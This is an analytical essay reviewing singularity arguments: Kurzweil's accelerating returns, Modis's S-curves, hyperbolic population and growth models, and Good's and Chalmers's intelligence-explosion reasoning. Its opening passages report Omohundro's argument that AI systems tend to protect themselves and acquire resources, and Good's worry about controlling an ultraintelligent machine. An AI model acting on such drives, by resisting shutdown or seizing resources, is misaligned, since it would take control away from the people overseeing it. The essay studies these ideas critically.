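Omohundro's general argument is that nearly every goal requires space, time, matter and usable energy, and that having more of them never makes a goal harder to achieve, because an agent can leave the surplus unused. He therefore expected very different systems to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, tendencies he called "drives". A system can act against these drives, but it would then pursue its goal less effectively.

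Real machines are not perfectly rational, but Omohundro argued that a machine able to redesign itself would have a reason to become more so. An agent with inconsistent preferences will accept a series of bets that is certain to leave it worse off, so competitors can exploit it. Evolution removes such weaknesses slowly, and only once something has begun to exploit them, whereas a machine that could redesign itself could remove them in advance.

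The example depends partly on the goal being open-ended. A robot told to win one game tonight would have little use for a bank's money, although it would still have a reason to stay switched on until the game ended. The argument also leaves out the effort and risk of obtaining resources, which might make theft a poor plan for a weak machine. Omohundro thought the drives could be resisted. Most people balance their ambitions against compassion, and societies punish those who don't. He thought that extending these restraints to machines would be one of the great challenges of the next century.

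### Telling a machine what people want

Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to show how hard the obvious remedy, giving the machine better goals, would be. They ask the reader to imagine an enormously powerful genie that follows its instructions to the letter. In 50 years it will return and enforce one moral theory throughout the universe for ever.

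They then consider several goals the genie could be given. A genie told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds, each repeating the same blissful moment. One told to minimise suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One told to satisfy people's desires might find it easiest to rewire their brains so that they wanted only to lie on the ground. Giving it rules instead would also fail, since rules can conflict and a clever enough machine would find ways around them.

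Learning from examples can also go wrong, because a machine may learn the wrong pattern. Muehlhauser and Helm repeat a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well, but someone then noticed that it had learned to recognise the weather, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without were taken on a cloudy one.

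People also can't simply write down their values, because they often don't know them. In one experiment, researchers asked men to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then secretly handed them the other photograph. Few noticed the switch, and the rest readily explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

Muehlhauser and Helm prefer to aim for the values people would have if they were better informed and more consistent. Yudkowsky had proposed a version of this in 2004 called "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they would like to be. The machine would work out where people's improved wishes agree and act on the wishes they share. Muehlhauser and Helm list open problems, such as whose values to include, how to extrapolate them, and whether the results would agree.

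In his reply, the philosopher Jordi Vallverdú rejected nearly all of this. He thought that ethics has no universal foundation, since every community has its own code, and he expected machines with different bodies to develop their own ethics. The first claim is a serious problem for the proposed solution, because the wishes of different communities might never converge. The second supports the original worry, because if different bodies produce different ethics, a powerful machine is unlikely to share human values by default.

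Yampolskiy and Fox reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Human minds are alike because evolution through sexual reproduction keeps human genomes similar, but engineers do not face that constraint. Artificial minds could also have far more computing power. They cite an estimate of 10¹¹ operations a second for the human brain, while the laws of physics allow a one-kilogram computer about 10⁵⁰. But they do not assume that an alien mind must be hostile. Evolution made people largely self-centred, whereas a designer could build a machine with no concern for itself and complete devotion to others. Yudkowsky's own chapter, on what he called friendly AI, also discusses how much artificial minds may differ from human ones and why people urgently need to allow for it.

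The economist Robin Hanson objected to controlling what machines value. He was replying to Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argue in Part I that an intelligence explosion is likely and recommend steps to keep it under control. Hanson saw their fear as an old one. As change speeds up, he argued, each generation lives to see more powerful descendants with values it dislikes, and it makes little difference whether those descendants are machines. He called the wish to hold back progress until someone can fix the values of the future "value totalitarianism". He was wary of the concentration of power this would require, but thought it belonged among the options. Yampolskiy and Fox's chapter suggests that his comparison is weakest in treating machines like children. Parents and children share the same kind of brain, which has limited how far their values could diverge, but machines might not have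 that kind of brain.

According to Eden and colleagues, James Miller argued that competition might produce a superintelligence that destroys the value of money, and that a firm able to build one would have incentives to make it unfriendly on purpose. The Bayesian Investor reviewer thought this pressure would come from shareholders in companies so large that no single investor has much influence. The reviewer was not very worried, because such a company might keep its project quiet and small investors would struggle to distinguish it from failed projects. This argument is weaker now that leading AI companies announce their ambitions openly.

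### Reception

Most of the published praise for *Singularity Hypotheses* comes from endorsements on the publisher's page. The endorsers liked the printed replies and the amount of space given to sceptics. One of them, the futurist David Wood, often disagreed with the contributors but thought the book could begin a serious classification of the issues. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey regretted that the book didn't address whether the kind of self-improvement a singularity needs might be provably impossible, just as it is provably impossible to write a program that can determine whether any given program will ever stop running.

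Independent readers had more varied opinions. The Bayesian Investor reviewer found the papers to be of "widely varying quality" but thought the discussions of machine ethics were fairly good. Nazaretyan (2014) reviewed the volume in *Minds and Machines*. Springer later published a second singularity volume in the same series, edited by Callaghan, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2017). Its first part covers the risks on the way to a singularity and how people might respond to them.

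## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the case for S-curves

Accelerating change relies more heavily on charts than any other singularity hypothesis, and most of the charts come from Ray Kurzweil. His law of accelerating returns is the claim that evolutionary and technological progress speeds itself up. Theodore Modis collected the data for one of Kurzweil's best-known charts, but he concludes from the same data that the rate of change is now about as high as it will ever be.

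### How one technology speeds up the next

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) bases his argument on a feedback loop in which people use their best tools to make better ones, so each advance shortens the wait for the next. For example, engineers design chips on computers, and faster computers help them design the next chips sooner. Kurzweil thinks biological evolution works the same way, with DNA making faster evolutionary "experiments" possible.

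As computers become cheaper and more useful, companies also spend more on improving them, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil calls the result "double" exponential growth.

Kurzweil accepts that no single method can improve forever. A paradigm, his word for a method such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. Engineers then switch to another method, which begins its own S-curve. Over a long enough period, a chain of these curves can look like one continuous exponential.

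His main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

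He also offered a simple model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W be knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their power:

V = aW, and dW/dt = bV.

Together these give dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, as e^(gt), the equation becomes

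dW/dt = ab·e^(gt)·W,

and the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially. The formula Kurzweil fitted to his data behaves this way. It implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2045. The curve never reaches infinity, so the equation alone does not produce a singularity in 2045 or any other year.

### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, dated the Singularity by choosing a threshold of computing capacity. He estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to do what a human brain does, or about 10²⁶ for ten billion brains. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that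 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with their machines.

The threshold is arbitrary, but the date does not depend much on it. When computing power doubles every eight months, a threshold a thousand times higher adds less than seven years. The date depends much more on whether the curve continues and whether computing capacity turns into intelligence. Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone would not be enough, and expected much of the software to come from studying the brain.

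### A chart that always ends today

Kurzweil's other famous exhibit, a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", plots how long ago each major event in the history of life and technology happened against the time until the next one. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the next event on the chart, the appearance of complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line.

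The line stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the present and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening in 1800.

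The reason is that the horizontal axis measures time before the present. On a straight line with the slope Kurzweil found, the gap after each event is a roughly fixed fraction of the event's age. If that fraction is one half, events fall 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, with infinitely many before today. The gaps shrink to nothing at the date from which the ages are measured, and whoever draws the chart chooses that date.

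Kelly's argument needs qualifying, because if the gaps were really converging on 2045, a chart drawn in 1800 would bend away from the straight line. But the bend would appear only in the last few points. Moving the end date by 245 years changes the age of a million-year-old event by about 0.02%, so nearly all the points carry no information about the date of a singularity.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that nobody should extend the line, because a logarithmic time axis cannot run into the future. He wrote that he had meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He thought a forecast needed an ordinary time axis, as in his charts of computing power. This is a fair defence of the law, but it means that the chart cannot be used to predict a singularity, despite its title, "Countdown to Singularity".

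### Who chooses the milestones

Even the past acceleration depends on which events go on the chart. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends were a game of connect-the-dots with arbitrary milestones. Kurzweil, in *One Half an Argument*, answered that adding more points made his trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier could imagine a calculating device from about 1901 that gave better value than those of 2001. This answer works well for calculators, whose speed and price anyone can check, but not for events such as the invention of agriculture, whose importance is a matter of judgement.

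A LessWrong article, *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, similarly argued that Kurzweil leaves out many technologies that break his law. Air travel is one example. Jets replaced propellers, much as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, but airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Concorde was faster, and airlines retired it in 2003 without a successor.

Kurzweil answered the objection to his milestones by combining 15 lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The combined lists showed the acceleration, so he concluded that it did not depend on his own selection. But Modis, who had gathered the lists, says that only 12 were independent. One had no dates until Modis added them, and another consisted of his own guesses. He also included a class assignment that a biology professor had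 posted online.

Even fully independent lists could share a bias. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote that the gaps between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years seem to shrink exponentially and to reach zero within a few decades. He then asked whether this impression came only from how people allocate memory to the past. The 2013 volume includes an updated version of his paper, with replies by Aaron Sloman and by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues.

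To see how strong this effect could be, suppose that important events happen at a constant rate and that a historian's chance of listing one is inversely proportional to its age. Ten times as many events happened between 1,000 and 2,000 years ago as between 100 and 200 years ago, but each is a tenth as likely to make the list, so the historian lists the same number from both periods. Such a list, plotted on Kurzweil's axes, would produce roughly his straight line without any acceleration, and it would have done so in Franklin's time too.

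Our better memory of recent events can't fully explain the apparent acceleration. The price of computing fell at an increasing rate over the twentieth century, and the Stone Age had no industrial revolution that people later forgot. But a milestone chart can't separate real acceleration from the effect of memory.

### Modis's ceiling

Modis (2012) argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, his chapter in the 2013 volume, that natural growth always follows S-curves. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply until they run short of grass, and he expects technologies to follow much the same pattern.

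He objects in particular to Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", the stage at which exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. An exponential has no knee, since on a logarithmic scale it is a straight line. On an ordinary scale it appears to bend, but stretching the vertical axis moves the bend.

Modis then offers his own definition of the knee as the point where growth begins to seriously affect society. He estimates that a process has by then reached 7% to 13% of its ceiling, so it can grow at most 14-fold after that. US oil production, for example, had reached about 7% of its eventual total in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport.

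The estimate depends on the ceiling, and Modis's ceilings have proved too low, the kind of error that Sandberg and colleagues warned about. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold from its level in about 2012. His newest data point, an Intel chip, had 3.1 billion transistors, while Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, about 30 times as many. He also thought that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, though he allowed that a new wave of growth might follow after a decade or so. More than nine in ten Americans are now online.

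His better argument is that a chain of S-curves can itself follow a larger S-curve. The discovery of the stable chemical elements followed this pattern. Chemists found them in four waves over three centuries, until there were none left to find. Even if computing moves to a new paradigm, the whole series of paradigms could still reach a ceiling.

In a reply published with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil protested that he had already made the same point about S-curves. He agreed that the series has a ceiling, but calculated from the physics of computation that a trillions-fold improvement was still possible. He argued that better software would add to this, citing a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

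The two men agree about the shape of the curve but disagree about how far away the ceiling is. Kurzweil at least bases his estimate on physics. Fitting a curve to past growth cannot show where the ceiling is.

Kurzweil's reply also narrowed his law. He dismissed Modis's examples of economic output, population and nuclear power because they "are not information technologies". In 2001 he had written that the law "applies to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process", and his 2005 book included the size of the economy. The narrower law is easier to defend, but the milestone chart is no longer evidence for it, because agriculture and the steam engine are not information technologies either.

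### Counting the missing milestones

Modis used the milestones to make a forecast. He grouped 302 events into 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the internet, and defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all 28 are equally important, then

change = constant ÷ time to the next milestone,

and shorter gaps mean bigger changes. He fitted two curves to the results. One was exponential, and the other was bell-shaped, as the rate of change is when the total follows an S-curve.

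| Next milestones | Date from the bell-shaped (logistic) fit | Date from the exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

Under the exponential fit, a milestone as important as the internet would arrive every six days by 2022, and the total change would become infinite within a year. Twenty years after his first forecast, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the first three milestones had appeared.

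This test requires faster acceleration than Kurzweil claimed, because Modis's exponential runs along the milestone number rather than time. Each milestone brings about twice as much change as the last, so each gap is about half as long, which makes growth hyperbolic over time. Kurzweil claimed only that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, but that claim also does poorly. Modis puts one milestone at about 1950 and the next at about 1995. If the rate had doubled every decade, about eight more should have arrived after 1995 and by 2026. Kurzweil could reply that his paradigm shifts are smaller events than Modis's milestones.

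In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) treats the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet or the printing press. It came ten years earlier than his logistic forecast had predicted and 14 years later than his exponential one. He then fitted a new curve to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, using 128 events, 25 of which ChatGPT had supplied for him to check and edit. The new curve puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052.

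AI has improved a great deal since 2023, and METR's time horizons were still rising exponentially in May 2026. Whether this changes Modis's count depends on how he groups events. He puts modern physics, radio, cars and aeroplanes into a single milestone around 1900, and by that standard all of AI from 2023 to 2026 could be one milestone. But if later historians give the systems of 2026 their own milestone, the gap would be three years instead of nearly thirty. By his formula, the change that began in 2023 would be about ten times what his curve predicts.

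So far the count favors Modis over the exponential fit, because only one milestone has arrived and that fit required many. But this isn't evidence that change is slowing. The last two completed gaps between milestones on his list are about 45 and 28 years, and the gaps lengthen only in the part of the curve he extrapolated. Modis also answers the objection that his milestones reflect faulty memory by arguing that the greatest events stay famous. He adds that the milestones that matter most to his fit are too recent to have been forgotten, though recent events are also the easiest to overrate.

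### Chaisson's many singularities

In his chapter "A Singular Universe of Many Singularities" in the 2013 volume, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson uses a physical measure, the energy flowing through a system each second divided by the system's mass, instead of a list of events. For the sun this is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. It is about 1.4 for a 70-kilogram human body running on 100 watts, and about 14 for the brain alone. For a modern society it is about 50, counting all the energy the society uses but only the mass of its people.

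Chaisson takes this figure as a measure of complexity. It is higher for living things than for stars, and higher still for brains and societies, and the more complex systems have generally appeared later. He sees the coming transition as one more in a series that includes the appearance of stars, life and thinking animals. Each brought something new, and none was a goal of evolution.

His measure can be a poor guide to complexity. A car engine that delivers 100 kilowatts and weighs 150 kilograms scores nearly 700, about 50 times as much as a brain, although few people would call the engine more complex. Engineers can also lower a computer chip's score by making it do the same work with less energy. Even if Chaisson is right about the cosmic series, a transition that is ordinary by the standards of the universe can still end human affairs as people know them.

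### What a trend can show without a cause

Nothing about the first complex cells explains when the web appeared. A curve that joins the two describes the past but gives no reason to expect the pattern to continue, and extending it can produce strange conclusions. Modis concluded that the universe has roughly another 15 billion years left because his bell-shaped curve is symmetrical and peaks in the 1990s.

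Kurzweil's account of computing is better because it includes a cause, so a failed prediction can point to a faulty assumption. His model requires the growth rate itself to keep rising. In 2001 he calculated that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2023. A leading graphics card of that time, Nvidia's RTX 4090, cost about $1,600 and performed roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second per $1,000, about a fiftieth of his figure, even with the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks. Computing kept getting cheaper very quickly, but not at the ever-faster rate the model requires. One likely reason is that the model assumes knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power people put into it, with no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

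Vernor Vinge hardly discusses the curves in his reply to Modis. He considers the critical question to be how much computing power and what software superhuman intelligence would require, and whether research will produce them. A price trend can help estimate when the computing power will be affordable, but not how much is enough or how the machines will affect the pace of research once they exist.

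## Population and economic growth over the long run

The longest records of accelerating growth concern people rather than computers. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth rate rises with its size, to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on the date in the title. That date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

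### The doomsday equation

Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until crowding slows them down, so their numbers follow an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues suspected that people were different. People can communicate, so a larger population might cooperate better against nature and grow faster instead of slower. They checked the idea against 24 population estimates, running from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and the best fit was

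N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. They put the margin of error on the date at five and a half years either way.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For about three decades the real population was larger than the formula predicted. As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. But the real growth rate had peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, and the formula's growth rate overtook it in the 1970s. The real population fell below the predicted one about twenty years later. By the start of 2025 the formula predicted growth of 53% a year, while the actual rate was below 1%.

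Population growth slowed mainly because birth rates fell as incomes rose. When wages are higher, parents, particularly women, give up more income for the time they spend on children, and longer schooling adds to the cost of each child. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* instead blames the formula's failure on its neglect of finite resources, but growth slowed while most people were getting richer and better fed. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed a "peoplo-stat", a set of laws or taxes to reduce the average family to just over two children. The world average is now close to that, and most countries reached that level without such measures.

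### More people, more ideas

The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, worked out why population might follow a hyperbola in the first place. His argument starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. So technology, A, grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, p:

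growth rate of A = g × p,

where g is the research productivity of one person.

Kremer then adds an assumption from Thomas Malthus. When better technology lifts income above a certain level, the population grows until income falls back. Land is fixed, so output is A × p^α, with α below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Income per person is A × p^(α−1). For that to stay constant, population has to grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, or three times as fast if α is two thirds. Putting the two parts together gives

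growth rate of p = [g/(1−α)] × p,

which is the simple hyperbolic equation.

He tested it on population estimates from one million BC, when there were about 125,000 human ancestors, to 1990. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. That share fell to 62% when he adjusted for the very unequal lengths of the periods. The slope hardly changed when he used only the data after 200 BC.

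His other test uses a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If ideas come from people, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived, and they had. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia. Tasmania came next, though its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. Flinders Island came last because everyone there had died out. Kremer puts the odds of that order arising by chance at 1 in 120.

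The order is suggestive, but it ranks only five places, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia, for example, had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. The model also predicts population densities poorly. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate he was using.

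### What the ancient figures are worth

Kremer's population estimates for dates before 10,000 BC come from a single 1960 article, and those from then until 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, reports that Angus Maddison's well-known estimates also draw heavily on the atlas for every date before 1500. The economist Bradford De Long used Kremer's population numbers to build his series for world output. Any agreement among these series is therefore partly due to their shared source.

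Kremer had a good answer to the worry about random errors, which would hide his pattern instead of creating it. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what he found. His answer doesn't cover a bias shared by everyone who filled gaps in the record. Kremer thought that McEvedy and Jones, if anything, imagined history as jumps followed by plateaus, which would have made his pattern harder to find.

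Even taken at face value, the figures show uneven growth. Between 1000 and 200 BC the population tripled from 50 to 150 million, growing 0.14% a year. Between AD 200 and 1000 it grew from 190 to 265 million, or only 0.04% a year, even though there were more people to have ideas. Kremer treats setbacks such as the decline of Rome and the Black Death as noise around the trend. One could also read the record as long spells of fairly steady growth with a few jumps between them.

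### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson describes long-run growth as a sequence of exponential phases. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he took De Long's series for world output, replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones based partly on genetics, and fitted a sum of four exponentials. In his fit, the hunting economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years and the industrial economy every 15 years. The average error was 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, partly because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has about three. One of the four, with a 58-year doubling time, has no obvious meaning and seems only to smooth the fit around the industrial revolution.

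*A Note on Historical Economic Growth* observes that recent growth could result from continuous acceleration or from a fundamentally new mode of growth. Which explanation is right affects the forecast, because a new mode would raise the question of whether another could follow.

Hanson thinks a new growth mode could follow industry. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he notes that each new mode grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before, and infers that the next economy might double every week to a month. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. He estimates the timing by counting doublings. Hunting lasted for nine and farming for seven, while industry had already gone through ten, so a new mode looked overdue. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before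 humans appeared, the change would come around 2075.

Hanson's extrapolation rests on only two transitions, or three if the arrival of humans counts as one. If Hanson is right that the next speedup is drawn from the same distribution as the earlier ones, then with two earlier values the new one is equally likely to be the lowest, middle or highest of the three, so the chance that it falls between them is only one in three. With three earlier values, the chance that it falls within their range is one in two. We also cannot infer from the pattern how likely it is that another transition will happen at all. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the century.

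His models have had mixed results when tested. When fitted only to data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The version he preferred, which lets modes blend gradually, predicted only 22-fold growth. When fitted to all the data, the preferred version gives industry an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years and has it overtake the older economy in 2020. World output should then have been growing at about 5.5% a year, halfway between the two modes' rates, but it has recently grown at about 3%.

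### Looking for a singularity in the accounts

Long-run series are too coarse to show whether a new mode of growth has begun. The Yale economist Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year and looked for signs of one in modern US statistics.

In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computers and software can replace labour and other inputs. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by using more than 10% more computing per worker, the elasticity of substitution is above one, and computing takes a growing share of the economy. Computing capital then helps to produce more computing capital, and growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below one, the slow-growing inputs limit growth, however cheap computing gets. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and computing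 that improved by 10% a year, growth exploded after about 70 years.

Nordhaus ran six tests, mostly on data up to about 2014:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous: close to one |
| Rising productivity growth | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes, but about 2100 before it reaches 80% |
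| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Yes, but more than a century from dominance |
| Hidden productivity gains showing up in other industries | No |

He concluded that the singularity was not near. The dates in the table are weak evidence about timing because they extend past trends in a straight line, whereas in his own simulation the change is slow for decades and then sudden. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Most of the tests check whether computers are replacing labour, so they could miss a speedup in research of the kind Kremer described. Faster productivity growth would be a sign of either change.

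Robert Gordon of Northwestern University was more pessimistic. In 2016 he argued that the great inventions of the century after 1870, such as electricity and the car, could happen only once and that later ones had not matched them. He expected output per hour in the United States to grow by only about 1.2% a year until 2040.

Both men were writing before the present generation of AI, but the official figures still show no takeoff. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put US growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported November's upward revision to 4.3%. That is strong growth, but quarterly rates vary widely. The rate was 0.2% at the end of 2025 and 2.2% in the spring of 2026. An economy growing at 4.3% doubles in about 16 years, compared with less than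 four at Nordhaus's threshold.

Productivity is the better test, because a building boom can raise output without making anyone's work more efficient. Productivity grew 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to CME Group. In the second quarter of 2026, output per hour was 2.2% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). So productivity has grown faster than Gordon expected, but it shows no sign of accelerating. Research is a small part of the economy, though, so a speedup there could take years to show in these economy-wide averages.

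### How machines could restore the loop

In Kremer's model, new ideas allowed the world to feed more people, and more people produced more ideas. Falling birth rates ended the first effect, because new technology now mostly makes people richer, and richer people have fewer children. Kremer also considered a version of the model in which inventions get harder as technology advances. With his estimates, technology grows about twice as fast as population in the long run, so if population stopped growing, technological progress would eventually slow toward zero too.

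Machines that can do research would restore the feedback from output to new ideas. New ideas would raise output, people would spend some of that output on more machines, and the machines would produce more ideas. Rising incomes make it easier to buy machines, but they lower the number of births. The loop could also run much faster with machines, since raising and training a human researcher takes more than twenty years. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once machines can substitute very effectively for labour.

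Whether machine researchers would make growth explosive depends on how much extra research they produce. In Kremer's estimates, the flow of new ideas is proportional to L^1.2 × A^0.4, where L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. If L grows in proportion to A, the flow of ideas is proportional to A^1.6, and any exponent above 1 gives hyperbolic growth. But the 1.2 comes partly from ancient population figures, and it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the flow of ideas. If researchers often duplicate one another's work and the true figure is 0.5, the combined exponent is 0.9 and the percentage growth rate falls over time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* similarly objects that forecasts of explosive growth follow trivially from knife-edge assumptions. Models of AI research are sensitive to their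 assumptions in the same way.

The loop also needs machines that can do nearly all of the work. Machines have been taking over tasks for centuries without causing explosive growth, and Hanson argues that this is because they usually made the remaining human tasks more valuable. Cheap mass-produced cars, for instance, raised the pay of the people who designed them. He expects rapid growth only when machines can take over a very large number of human jobs at once, because until then the economy depends on workers, whose numbers can't increase quickly.

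## The intelligence explosion argument, premise by premise

If machines could do research, new ideas would once again help to produce more researchers. I. J. Good's argument concerns a tighter loop, in which machines research how to design better machines like themselves. Good had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In the lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that once a machine was "good enough", people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

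### Good's argument and its missing step

The famous version comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In numbered steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
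4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

People who quote the argument often leave out the condition in step 5, which makes Good sound more optimistic than he was. The condition is demanding because people would depend on the machine itself to tell them how to control it. According to his assistant Leslie Pendleton, Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction.

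The logical gap is between steps 3 and 4. Suppose people build a machine that designs better than they do. The best machine it can design should then be better than the best that people can design, and so better than the first machine, which people designed. This comparison with people gives only one improvement, because the new machine is already beyond anything they could have built. For the process to continue, the new machine must also be a better designer than its maker, and by enough to repeat the gain. Good's argument requires this to happen many times, but he doesn't state it in any of his steps.

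On British television in 1962, B. V. Bowden said that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that at double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. In a 1962 essay, he had pointed out that machines could work together as a single machine, whereas the members of a human committee have to rely on slow speech. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

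### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, split the argument into smaller steps so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, used three labels. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

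1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. These limits are generous, and Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence is rising anyway, with IQ scores going up by about three points a decade. Chalmers (2012) answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that 300 years at that rate would add 90 points, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but nothing like the gap between a human and a mouse.

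Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. He regarded the evolutionary argument as weaker because intelligence may evolve on very few planets, and we would find ourselves on one of them however unlikely it was.

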